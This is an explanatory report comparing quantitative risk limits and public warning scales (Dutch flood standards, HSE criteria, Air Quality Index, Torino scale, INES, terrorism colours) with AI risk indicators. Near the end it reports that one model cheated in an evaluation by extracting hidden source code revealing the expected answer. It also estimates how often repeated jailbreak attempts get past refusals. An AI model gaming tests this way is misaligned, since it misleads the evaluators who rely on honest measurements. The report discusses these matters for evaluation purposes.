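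HSE is stricter about new homes than about existing ones. It advises planning authorities against most significant housing developments near a chemical plant if a resident's yearly risk of death would exceed 10 in a million, a tenth of the limit for the general public. Refusing permission for new homes is relatively cheap, whereas making an existing plant safer can be very expensive. This policy applies Fischhoff's argument that acceptable risk depends on the available options.

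A criterion for accidents that kill 50 people doesn't cover those that kill 10 or 500, so engineers draw an FN curve, which shows how often accidents kill *N* or more people. In an invented example, a chemical site has two possible accidents. A fire that would kill 10 people is expected once in 200,000 years, and a toxic cloud that would kill 100 is expected once in 2 million years. Both accidents kill at least 10, so the curve at *N* = 10 is the sum of their frequencies, 5.5 per million years. Only the cloud kills 100, so the curve falls to 0.5 per million years at *N* = 100.

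The regulator can draw a limit on the same diagram and require the curve to stay below it. *Flood risk evaluation*, a textbook chapter, gives the Dutch guideline for an industrial installation as

*F*(*N*) ≤ 10⁻³ / *N*²,

where *F*(*N*) is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill *N* or more people. For 10 deaths, the limit is 0.001/100, or one in 100,000 a year. For 100 deaths, it is 0.001/10,000, or one in 10 million. The invented site meets the limit at 10 deaths but exceeds it fivefold at 100.

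For an accident with 50 deaths, the Dutch formula gives a limit of one in 2.5 million a year, which is 500 times stricter than the British criterion. However, the British figure is the level above which risk is unacceptable, and a company whose risk is below it still has to reduce that risk further.

### Whether large accidents should count for more

The exponent of 2 in the Dutch formula means that an accident with ten times as many deaths must be 100 times less likely. With an exponent of 1, it would have to be only ten times less likely, and each death would count equally regardless of the accident's size. The Dutch exponent is much higher than the 1.2 that American nuclear advisers proposed in 1980 and the NRC dropped.

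*Flood risk evaluation* attributes the extra weight to the public's aversion to large numbers of deaths. Other reasons are that a disaster can overwhelm hospitals, wipe out whole families and leave too few people to rebuild a community, none of which appears in a count of deaths.

The objection is that each victim loses as much in a small accident as in a large one, and that giving disasters extra weight can lead to more deaths overall. At the invented site, the fire and the cloud each cause an average of 5 deaths per 100,000 years. Suppose the owner can afford either sprinklers that would eliminate the fire or a filter that would make the cloud five times less likely. The sprinklers would prevent 5 deaths per 100,000 years and the filter only 4, but the owner has to buy the filter because the site breaks the guideline at 100 deaths.

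Giving extra weight to accidents with many victims is reasonable if the weight represents damage beyond the deaths. An exponent of 2 is harder to defend, because it treats one accident with 100 victims as equivalent to 10,000 accidents with one victim each. A regulator could count the additional damage directly, as Dutch flood analysts do when they put a price on lost property and evacuation. Other regulators have avoided choosing an exponent. HSE's criterion sets one point on the diagram without specifying the slope, and the FAA applies the same limit to a failure that kills two people as to one that kills 400.

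The exponent greatly affects the limit for disasters larger than any industrial accident. If we extended the Dutch formula to the deaths of all 8 billion people, the limit would be about one in 60 billion trillion a year. With an exponent of 1, it would be one in 8 trillion. Engineers devised the formula for chemical plants, and no conceivable evidence could show that a technology meets either limit.

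Limiting each site separately also leaves the national total uncontrolled, because ten sites may together cause ten times as many disasters as one. HSE partly addresses this by treating all of a company's units within one site boundary as a single activity, so the company cannot gain an extra allowance by dividing up its plant on paper.

### From a chance of drowning to 234 stretches of dike

In the Netherlands, one storm can flood several regions at once, so the national total is a concern. The flood of February 1953 killed 1,800 people and cost about 10 percent of the country's yearly output, according to *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands*. A government committee then weighed the cost of stronger dikes against the damage they would prevent, and arrived at a standard of one in 10,000 a year for the most valuable area, Central Holland.

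That standard required dikes to withstand a water level that the sea would exceed once in 10,000 years on average. The level was an imperfect surrogate indicator for flooding, because water seeping under a dike can carry away sand and undermine the dike before the water reaches the top. Since 1 January 2017, Dutch standards have limited the probability of flooding itself.

ENW, a Dutch network of flood-protection experts, explains how the government derived the new standards. It started from a limit on individual risk, under which nobody living behind the main dikes should have more than a one in 100,000 yearly chance of dying in a flood. This happens to equal the bus commuter's risk. A resident's risk is

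chance of a flood × chance of dying in it × share of people not evacuated.

Analysts can therefore calculate the highest acceptable chance of a flood by dividing one in 100,000 by the other two terms. The chance of dying depends mainly on how deep the water gets and how fast it rises. It is highest in small, deep polders (low-lying land enclosed by dikes) because they fill quickly.

| Area | Chance of dying if caught in a flood | Highest yearly flood chance, nobody evacuated | Highest yearly flood chance, 90% evacuated |
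|---|---|---|---|
| Small, deep polder | 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Large, deep polder | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Shallow polder | 0.1% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |

Evacuation makes a tenfold difference here, so an optimistic assumption about traffic could justify a much weaker dike. Analysts averaged over several scenarios, always including a flood without warning, and assumed that few people would leave the crowded coastal areas in time. The neighbourhood with the highest risk determines the standard for the whole stretch of dike. If water can reach a neighbourhood through either of two stretches, each may need a stricter standard.

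The analysts then asked whether stronger dikes would be worth the money. They counted €6.7 million for each death and €12,500 for each person affected, plus the economic damage. A flood that would cost €10 billion and has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year causes an average loss of €10 million a year, which can justify a lot of dike strengthening. The standard was based on either this cost-benefit result or the limit on individual risk, whichever was stricter. The individual risk limit was stricter for about a third of the stretches, and it mattered most in deep polders.

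Finally, they checked the whole country against an FN limit. *Derivation of new safety standards in the Netherlands* reports that the risk of mass deaths had been above the usual acceptable level, and that stricter dike standards would bring it below. ENW estimates that once every dike meets its standard, the yearly chance of a flood killing 10,000 or more people will be about one in 100,000. Six stretches of dike in the southwest received standards that account for the unusually large number of people a flood there could kill.

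Politicians made the final choice and in many cases adopted the calculated results. The law set a standard for each of 234 stretches, which average 15 kilometres long. On ENW's map, the maximum permitted yearly chance of flooding ranges from one in 100 to one in a million. According to the Delta Programme, the government's flood-protection programme, the standards moved into the Environment Act in January 2024. The government still amends them. Staatsblad (2025), the official journal of Dutch legislation, contains changes to several stretches from January 2026, including one that now covers a new island at IJburg in Amsterdam.

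Each stretch also has a stricter "alert value". If an assessment finds that the chance of flooding exceeds this value, the dike's managers must inform the minister. They also meet one of the conditions for a subsidy. The alert gives them time to strengthen the dike before the chance of flooding reaches the legal limit. Many dikes may still fall short of the new standards, since the government's target is for all of them to comply by 2050. The current national assessment runs from 2023 to 2035, according to Rijkswaterstaat's *Nieuwe Omgevingsregeling primaire waterkeringen*.

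### What the flood maps tell residents

The Delta Programme's *What are the consequences of the new policy relating to flood risk* summarizes this for the public in one sentence: the chance of drowning may not exceed one in 100,000 a year anywhere behind the dikes. That sentence specifies the harm and the exposure base, which many published risk figures omit.

Maps of the dike standards are easier to misread. *New flood safety standards and legal considerations*, an online map with commentary, labels each stretch of dike with its target in years. The government demands more of a "30,000-year" dike than of a "300-year" dike because a flood behind it would do far more damage. ENW says the standards make the risk almost equal across the areas that can flood. But a resident behind the "300-year" dike might conclude from the map that she is 100 times worse off than someone behind the "30,000-year"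 dike.

ENW's map of individual risk is closer to what a resident wants to know. It colours each area by the yearly chance that an individual there dies in a flood: below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 100,000, or above one in 100,000. A companion map shows the expected economic damage per hectare. Both maps assume that every dike already meets its standard, so behind a weak dike they show the risk the government is aiming for, which may be lower than the present risk.

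People often ask how likely a major flood is somewhere in the country, but ENW cannot give them a figure. Adding up the chances for 234 stretches would give the wrong answer because a single storm threatens many of them at once. ENW can say only that the national chance is higher than the chance for the weakest stretch.

### Why the limits cannot be compared directly

| Limit | Exposure base | Set by | Legal force | Published in |
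|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic aircraft failure, 1 in a billion | One failure condition, per flight hour | British regulators; the FAA since 1982 | Guidance on meeting a binding rule | FAA advisory circular |
| Death of a worker, 1 in 1,000 | One person, per year | HSE | Guides HSE's decisions; the duty to reduce risk is binding | HSE's 2001 document |
| Death of a member of the public, 1 in 10,000 | One person, per year | HSE | Same | Same |
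| Accident killing 50 or more, 1 in 5,000 | One industrial site, per year | HSE, after a ministerial decision | Same | Same |
| Death in a flood, 1 in 100,000 | One person at a given place, per year | Dutch government and parliament | Statutory basis for the dike standards | Environment Act |
| Flooding, 1 in 100 to 1 in a million | One stretch of dike, per year | Dutch government and parliament | Binding, with compliance planned by 2050 | Dutch legislation and public maps |

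The forum post *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* lists limits from seven fields on a single logarithmic scale, although some are per hour and others per year, per rocket launch or per lifetime. The aircraft limit is one in a billion per flight hour for each failure condition. An aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year, with 100 failure conditions at that limit, would have a catastrophic failure about once in 3,300 years. That is three times as often as permitted by the American limit for damage to a reactor core, which is one in 10,000 a year. On the post's scale, the aircraft limit appears 100,000 times stricter than the reactor limit because it covers one failure condition for one hour, while the reactor limit covers a whole year.

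The same conversion gives a passenger's yearly risk. If she spends 100 hours a year on such aircraft and every catastrophic failure kills everyone aboard, her yearly risk of death is 100 × 100 ÷ 1,000,000,000, or one in 100,000. Under these assumptions, the aviation and Dutch flood limits allow her the same yearly risk, although their figures in the table differ by a factor of 10,000.

Limits with the same unit may measure the risk to different people. HSE calculates the risk to a hypothetical person, such as the one most exposed to the hazard. Dutch regulators of industrial sites assess the risk at a location as if someone were always there, which Primatech's *Understanding risk tolerance criteria* (2012) describes as the highest risk anyone there could face. The Dutch flood calculation lowers the risk to account for people who leave in time.

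The limits also differ in what they require once they are met. The British public limit of one in 10,000 allows ten times the risk of the Dutch flood limit, but a British company that meets it must still pay for every further precaution that is reasonably practicable. A Dutch dike that meets its standard needs no strengthening until its condition deteriorates or the law changes.

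## Public warning scales for air quality, asteroids, nuclear accidents and terrorism

A public warning scale has to keep up with a danger that can change overnight, whereas a Dutch flood standard stays the same until the government changes the law. Most people who rely on a warning scale see only a number or a colour. Americans can check the Air Quality Index before going for a run. Astronomers rate possible asteroid impacts from 0 to 10, nuclear regulators rate accidents up to 7, and the US government rated the threat of terrorism by colour from 2002 to 2011.

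### How the Air Quality Index works

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) converts measurements of common pollutants into an index from 0 to 500, with six coloured categories. EPA's *Final Updates to the Air Quality Index (AQI) for Particulate Matter* (2024) lists the break points, or concentrations at which the category changes, for the fine particles found in soot and smoke.

| Category | Index | Micrograms per cubic metre, before May 2024 | Since May 2024 |
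|---|---|---|---|
| Good (green) | 0–50 | 0–12.0 | 0–9.0 |
| Moderate (yellow) | 51–100 | 12.1–35.4 | 9.1–35.4 |
| Unhealthy for sensitive groups (orange) | 101–150 | 35.5–55.4 | 35.5–55.4 |
| Unhealthy (red) | 151–200 | 55.5–150.4 | 55.5–125.4 |
| Very unhealthy (purple) | 201–300 | 150.5–250.4 | 125.5–225.4 |
| Hazardous (maroon) | 301 and above | 250.5 and above | 225.5 and above |

Within a category, the index rises in a straight line. The formula is in the federal regulations, which the government publishes online as the eCFR:

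*I* = *I*₁ + (*C* − *C*₁) × (*I*₂ − *I*₁) ÷ (*C*₂ − *C*₁)

Here *C* is the day's average concentration, *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the break points on either side of it, and *I*₁ and *I*₂ are the index values at those break points. On a smoky day with 130 micrograms per cubic metre, the index is 201 + (130 − 125.5) × (300 − 201) ÷ (225.4 − 125.5), or 205, which is in the purple band.

The line relating pollution to the Air Quality Index is steeper in some categories than in others, so the index isn't proportional to pollution. For fine particles, an index of 200 means about 3.5 times as much pollution as an index of 100. Local agencies calculate the index for each pollutant and publish only the highest result, so a day with one pollutant at 140 looks the same as a day with three at 140.

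The two lowest break points come from legal air standards. An index of 50 corresponds to the standard for the annual average, 9 micrograms, and an index of 100 to the standard for a single day, 35 micrograms. The EPA bases the higher break points on evidence about how serious the health effects are and how many people they affect.

Putting a yearly limit on a daily scale can hide a breach of that limit. A city with 20 micrograms every day would have a yearly average more than double the legal limit, but its index would be 71 all year, which is yellow, or "moderate". It would never reach the level at which its air agency must name the groups at risk.

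### The 2024 revision and the dispute over the standard

When the EPA lowered the yearly standard from 12 to 9 micrograms in 2024, it moved the top of the green band to match. A day with 10 micrograms used to score 42 (green) and now scores 53 (yellow). The EPA also lowered some of the upper break points in response to newer health research, so the smoky day with 130 micrograms went from 189 (red) to 205 (purple). The agency warned that many places would have more yellow days even though their air had not become worse. Anyone who compares the number of yellow days before and after May 2024 could easily conclude that the air had worsened.

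The EPA's scientific advisory committee agreed unanimously that a limit of 12 micrograms per cubic metre for fine particles (PM2.5) was too lax, but its members disagreed about what should replace it. Most favoured a limit between 8 and 10, and a minority favoured 10 to 11, according to the journalist Steven Jones (2026) in *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling*. The law requires the EPA to protect public health with an adequate margin of safety and, unlike British safety law, doesn't let it consider cost. But the standard is still a concentration, and the EPA doesn't state how many deaths it is willing to tolerate.

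In November 2025, after a change of president, the EPA asked a federal appeals court to cancel the agency's own 2024 standard for fine particle pollution, Bloomberg Law's *EPA Revokes Defense of Stricter Fine Particle Pollution Rule* (2025) reported. The court unanimously refused in June 2026. Harvard EELP's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* describes the request as part of a pattern in which the administration asks courts to remove rules to avoid the public procedure for repealing them.

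In August, industry groups and 25 states asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling, according to *Industries, States Take Soot Rule Fight To Supreme Court* (Lotshaw, 2026). By then, another federal judge had ordered the EPA to decide by 6 February 2027 which areas fail the standard. The EPA also appealed that order, but on 2 October it published the decisions it intends to make. Jones reported in mid-November that the standard was still in force. If the EPA had won, it would have had good reason to move the top of the green band back to 12 micrograms, and the day with 10 micrograms would have been rated green again, although the air was the same.

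There is some evidence that people act on air-quality warnings. The economists Joshua Graff Zivin and Matthew Neidell found that smog alerts in Los Angeles reduced attendance at the zoo and an observatory. When officials issued alerts two days in a row, the effect had largely worn off by the second day, perhaps because people can postpone an outing once but not indefinitely. Those alerts were for high ozone under an older system, so the study is only indirect evidence about today's colour-coded warnings. It suggests that an occasional warning works better than a long run of them.

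### The Torino scale and asteroid 2024 YR4

The Torino scale rates a possible asteroid impact by its probability and its energy, measured in megatons of TNT. An asteroid the size of a basketball court could release about one megaton, according to The Planetary Society's *How astronomers rank dangerous asteroids (and what that means for you)*. Anything below one megaton rates 0, even if the impact is certain. The object that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 released about half a megaton, so it would have rated 0, but it injured more than 1,000 people, mostly through broken glass.

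For an asteroid that could devastate a city, a chance of impact below 1 percent usually means level 0 or 1, a chance of at least 1 percent means level 3, and a certain impact means level 8. Bigger asteroids reach higher levels, up to 10 for a certain impact that could threaten civilisation. Because the rating combines the probability of impact with the asteroid's size, readers can't tell from a higher rating alone whether the impact has become more likely or the asteroid has turned out to be larger.

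Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4, roughly 40 to 90 metres wide, in December 2024 and calculated that it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. In late January 2025 the estimated chance of impact passed 1 percent, and the asteroid's rating on the Torino scale rose from 1 to 3. Few objects reach level 3 and none has gone above 4, according to the broadcaster WOKV. The estimate peaked at about 3 percent on 18 February. Within a week it had fallen to a few thousandths of a percent, and the rating returned to 0.

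It is normal for an asteroid's estimated chance of hitting Earth to rise before it falls. Early observations fix the asteroid's path only roughly, so astronomers know that it will cross Earth's orbit somewhere within a long band, but not where. Suppose the band is 1.3 million kilometres long, the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere in it, and Earth, which is about 13,000 kilometres wide, lies inside. The chance of impact is then 1 percent. Now suppose new observations shrink the band to a third of its length. The chance rises to 3 percent if Earth is still inside the band, even though the asteroid hasn't changed course, and drops to zero if Earth is outside it.

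Suppose astronomers are tracking 100 such asteroids. New observations rule out an impact for about 67 of them and raise the estimate for the other 33 to 3 percent. On average, one of those 33 will hit, and the estimates for the other 32 will later fall to zero. Newspapers are more likely to write about the 33 than the 67, so their readers mostly see estimates that rise and then collapse. The 3 percent estimate was not a mistake for any of the 33, and the rise from 1 to 3 percent was no reason to expect a further rise.

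The public has often interpreted these changes differently. Richard Binzel, the astronomer who created the scale, said in Astronomy's *Impact risk scale revised* that warnings of very unlikely impacts had frightened people, the opposite of what he wanted. Donald Yeomans, who managed NASA's work on near-Earth objects, said people saw NASA predict an impact one day and withdraw it the next. In 2005 astronomers reworded the scale to make clear that further observations usually reduce the risk to zero. They changed the label for Level 1 from events "meriting careful monitoring" to "normal".

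The scale's founding paper, *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale*, recommends always publishing the rating with the date of the encounter. The revised wording for level 3 also uses the date, calling for attention from the public and officials if the encounter is less than ten years away, as it was for 2024 YR4.

### The nuclear event scale and Fukushima

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) rates events that have already happened, so it doesn't include a probability. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency convened the experts who developed it in 1990. Levels 1 to 3 are "incidents" and levels 4 to 7 are "accidents". The IAEA describes each level as about ten times more severe than the one below, which would make a level 7 accident about 1,000 times as severe as a level 4.

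Energy Encyclopedia's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* warns against treating the levels as fixed multiples of one another. The caution is sensible because the rating covers harm to people and the environment, damage to the barriers that hold radioactive material in, and the loss of safety systems when nothing has escaped. Regulators can measure whether one release was ten times larger than another, but they have no obvious unit for comparing the severity of two safety system failures.

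On 12 March 2011, the day after the tsunami, Japanese regulators gave the first damaged reactor at Fukushima a provisional rating of 4. They raised the rating to 5 on 18 March and to 7 on 12 April. Taken literally, the three-level rise meant that the accident had become 1,000 times worse in a month, although the worst of the release was over by April. Critics saw the delay as a sign that officials had played the accident down.

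Part of the change came from how the regulators defined an event. They first rated the reactors separately, then rated three of them together by their total release. But on a scale where each level represents a tenfold increase, combining three equal releases adds only about half a level, so this cannot by itself explain the jump from 5 to 7. Better estimates of how much radioactive material had escaped must have mattered more.

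Countries may publish a provisional rating when they lack information and explain any difference when they publish the final one, according to *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*, a page by the Spanish industry association Foro Nuclear. Publishing a provisional rating was reasonable, since waiting a month to publish anything would have been worse. But it was a mistake to give a single number when nobody knew how much radioactive material had escaped. "At least 5, possibly 7" would have been more honest, and the experiments on unemployment figures suggest that giving a range like this reduces trust in an agency only slightly.

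Another problem is that the nuclear accident scale stops at level 7, so Chernobyl and Fukushima have the same rating, although Fukushima released only about a tenth as much radioactive material. Lower on the scale, a tenfold difference would put two accidents a whole level apart.

The slow rating probably did little direct harm because nobody needed it to decide what to do. On 12 March, when the rating was still 4, the Japanese government ordered everyone within 20 kilometres of the plant to leave. INES levels describe how significant an event is and, unlike the colours the NRC gives to American reactors, don't determine what a regulator does next.

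### Why the terrorism colours failed

The George W. Bush administration introduced the Homeland Security Advisory System in March 2002, six months after the 11 September attacks. It had five levels: green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). The government never used the lowest two, as FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* pointed out, so yellow was the normal level in practice.

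In 2006, after the discovery of a plot to blow up airliners flying from Britain, the US government raised the terrorism threat level for aviation to red and then lowered it to orange. In August 2009 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) still listed yellow for the country and orange for all flights, and by September the level had not changed for three years, according to the Associated Press (2009). DHS's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2009) advised people to prepare an emergency kit, make a family plan and report anything suspicious. This advice is sensible at every level, so a change of colour gave people nothing new to do.

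That year the department asked a 17-member task force that included Democrats, Republicans, mayors and police executives to review the system. The task force presented its findings on 15 September (Homeland Security Advisory Council, *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009*, 2009). It concluded that there was at best public indifference to the system and at worst "a disturbing lack of public confidence" in it (quoted in Truthdig, *Terror Alerts Stuck on Yellow*).

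The Homeland Security Advisory System also lacked staff to run it in a crisis. An extract from the review on the website Security Debrief calls for criteria for changing the threat level, a procedure for applying them to new intelligence, and a procedure for giving the public the information that led to a change. Without published criteria, people outside the government could not tell whether a change reflected a new threat or a political motive. *Report Recommends Simpler Homeland Security Advisory System* (2009), a library's summary of the review, notes that some had long suspected political motives.

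Some members of the review panel wanted to abolish the colours, but all agreed that the system needed reform if it survived, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel to Homeland Security*. The review recommended three levels instead of five. It also identified two main audiences, the public and institutions such as police forces. An orange alert can be useful to a police force that has standing orders for it, but a family without such orders learns very little from it.

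Clear criteria would have helped, but terrorism is harder to rate on a scale than air pollution. A precise public rule for raising the terrorism level could show plotters how much the government knows, a problem that air quality limits don't have. The rating is also hard to check afterwards. If no attack follows an orange alert, the alert may have deterred one, or there may never have been a plot.

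In April 2011 the department replaced the colours with the National Terrorism Advisory System. It had two kinds of alert, "elevated" for a credible threat and "imminent" for one that is also specific and about to happen. Each alert describes the threat as far as secrecy allows, recommends precautions and has an end date. The government therefore has to decide to renew an alert and can't just leave it in place, as it tended to do with yellow. In 2015 the department added bulletins about general trends, which brought back some of the vagueness of the colours.

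### The scales compared

| Test | Air Quality Index | Torino scale | INES | Terrorism colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a harm? | Partly: ill health, with groups at risk named above 100 | Yes: local, regional or global destruction | Partly: mixes harm to people with lost safety margin | No: any kind of attack |
| States an exposure base? | Yes: one area, one day | Yes: one encounter, on a given date | Partly: one event, which may cover several reactors | No: no period, and usually no place |
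| Offers a fair comparator? | Yes: legal standards | At the top levels: how often such impacts occur | Yes: past events at the same level | No |
| Shows uncertainty? | No | Partly: probability affects the level | Only by marking a rating as provisional | No |
| Says what follows? | Yes: health advice by category | Partly: who should pay attention | No | General vigilance for the public, measures for agencies |

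The Air Quality Index does best overall, but it communicates uncertainty poorly. Jones reports concerns that a type of monitor common in the southern and eastern United States may read too high. Near the boundary between two categories, a small error of this kind can change a day's rating from green to yellow, and a resident who sees an index of 53 can't tell whether this has happened.

Anyone can apply the index's formula, so people outside the government can catch mistakes in it, which they could not do with an orange terrorism alert. In April 2026 Falak Sher Ali, a chemist in Pakistan, told the EPA that a worked example in its guidance had 0.78 where it should have had 0.078 (Ali, 2026, *Correction in of Technical Assistance Document (EPA-454/B-24-002)*). The federal regulation has a larger error in its ozone example, which uses break points that are no longer in the regulation's table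 and arrives at 206 when the current table gives 226. Both errors are harmless and took only a calculator to find.

The index is also the only one of the four scales with break points tied to legal limits. An area whose yearly average is above 9 micrograms can face new duties to clean up its air, so the boundary between green and yellow reflects a decision with consequences for polluters. The Torino scale's 1 percent line marks the point at which an asteroid deserves attention, but no authority has decided how much asteroid risk to tolerate. AI companies' capability levels also aren't based on an authority's decision about how much risk to tolerate.

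Even good advice can stop matching a warning scale when the scale changes. Washington State Legislature's *WAC 296-820-860*, a table in the state's regulations, advises people to limit their time outside when the air is "unhealthy" and to stay inside when it is "very unhealthy", but it uses the break points from before 2024. On the smoky day with 130 micrograms, the table advises people only to limit their time outside, even though the federal index rates the air "very unhealthy" (purple).

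## The indicators now used for AI and how well they can be read

AI has no counterpart to the Air Quality Index. People who want to know how dangerous AI is have to choose among labels and figures from companies, outside testers and forecasters, in units that don't convert into one another. The table applies the five tests to six kinds of indicator. It includes crash rates because self-driving cars are the clearest case in which analysts count the harm itself.

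| Indicator | Names a harm? | States an exposure base? | Offers a fair comparator? | Shows uncertainty? | Says what follows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability levels | Partly: a dangerous skill | No | No | Rarely | Yes: stronger safeguards |
| Length of tasks | No | No | Yes: human working time | Yes, but not all of it | No |
| Verbal ratings | Partly | Rarely | No | No | Rarely |
| Incident counts | Partly: mixes grave and trivial | Partly: a year, but no amount of use | No | No | No |
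| Expert forecasts | Yes, under differing definitions | Usually: an end date | Rarely | Partly: the spread of opinion | No |
| Self-driving crash rates | Yes | Yes: miles driven | Yes: human drivers | Yes | Not by themselves |

### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical"

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI grades its models by what they can do in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, using two levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. Both conditions are capability thresholds and include no probability of harm.

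On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model then in development. OpenAI had rated earlier models no higher than High. On 1 September, it moved Astra to Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026), and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

The evidence came from tests and from expert judgement. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led trials, it broke out of a hardened browser's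 protective sandbox and combined several flaws to take full control of a hardened operating system.

The definition requires "many" systems but gives no number, and the expert trials that OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system. The designation may well be right, but an outsider can't check it the way a chemist in Pakistan used a calculator to check the air-quality formula.

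"Cannot rule out" was a good way to report an unfinished assessment because readers could see which way the rating might move. Without waiting for the final tests, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its tightened security rules.

The word "Critical" is more likely to mislead. A reader who sees a company release a Critical model within two days may conclude that the company is reckless or that the word means little. The level describes what the model could do with the right tools and access, while the decision to release it depends on how well the safeguards work. A key control indicator is a measurable sign of how well they work. OpenAI published one for Astra, which refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of tests designed to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

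The 91.5 percent refusal rate needs its own exposure base, because it makes the model sound much safer against an attacker who can retry than it is. Suppose an attacker tries ten wordings of a request, and each has an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting past the refusal. The chance that at least one gets past is 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or 59 percent. This is not the chance of a successful attack, because OpenAI has further defences behind the refusals, including software that scans conversations for abuse.

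The plain-language explanation in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) is better than the label. It states that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. A minister can understand that, but it leaves out how likely anyone is to use this skill for harm.

### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic has a capability threshold that is closer to a number. Rodriguez describes it in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* as the point where Anthropic's AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In August 2026 Anthropic judged that its models had not reached that point. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data.

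The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval includes the threshold of 2. METR's best guess is that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the speed-up, and counting only that share lowers the figure to about 1.7. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, nevertheless thought the threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

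Reasonable people can disagree about which side of the threshold Anthropic was on in October. An interval this wide calls for a margin like the one the town left for its brake pads, so that action starts before the best estimate reaches the limit. Readers also can't check most of METR's reasoning for the 80 percent, because Anthropic redacted it from the public version.

Another indicator of the same thing gave a figure far above 1.9. In informal polls and interviews, employees using the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Someone who saw only this figure would form a very different picture. The figures may differ because people overrate their own productivity, or because faster individual work doesn't speed up a company's progress while it waits for experiments to finish.

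### Human working time as a unit

METR is best known for measuring AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, in human working time. Its contractors, mostly software and machine-learning professionals with about five years' experience, attempt a set of software tasks, and METR takes the average time of those who succeed as each task's length. A model attempts each task about six times. METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half.

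The curve relates the odds of success to the length of the task. Suppose a model has a time horizon of two hours, and its odds of success double whenever the task is half as long. Its odds are even at two hours, 2 to 1 (67 percent) at one hour, and 4 to 1 (80 percent) at 30 minutes. At eight hours it succeeds 20 percent of the time. The same model therefore has a 50 percent horizon of two hours and an 80 percent horizon of 30 minutes, and a company could truthfully advertise either.

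Hours of work are a popular unit because everyone understands them, and they convey change more quickly than a table of percentages on a technical exam. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, argues that a busy policymaker who could follow only one indicator should probably choose this one. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists the chart's values: 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

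Readers also misread the chart in ways that METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tries to correct. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Models usually finish such tasks several times faster, so the horizon is not how long a model can work alone. The tasks are nearly all software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the horizon doesn't cover everything a person can do in two hours. The human in the comparison is closer to a new hire who has never seen the project than to an experienced colleague. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the model's chance of success on each one. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

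The horizon's most important limitation is that it is not tied to any specific harm. As The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out, the chart does not measure how many jobs AI could displace or how likely an AI takeover is, though people have cited it for both.

Equal steps on the chart may not be equal steps in ability either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The air-quality index also has uneven steps, but the EPA chose them deliberately and publishes the formula.

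Changing the tasks also changes the measured horizons, just as changing the break points changed the values for air quality. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, although the models were the same. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days (METR, 2026). Over a year, the first rate multiplies the horizon by 4.6 and the second by 6.9.

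### Three values for one model

METR publishes a range with each estimate. Its 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours, partly because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left few tasks that could show its upper limit. Since May 2026 METR has warned that it cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours with those tasks.

The published range can still leave out the largest source of uncertainty. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The result depended on how METR treated the attempts in which the model cheated (METR, 2026).

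| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

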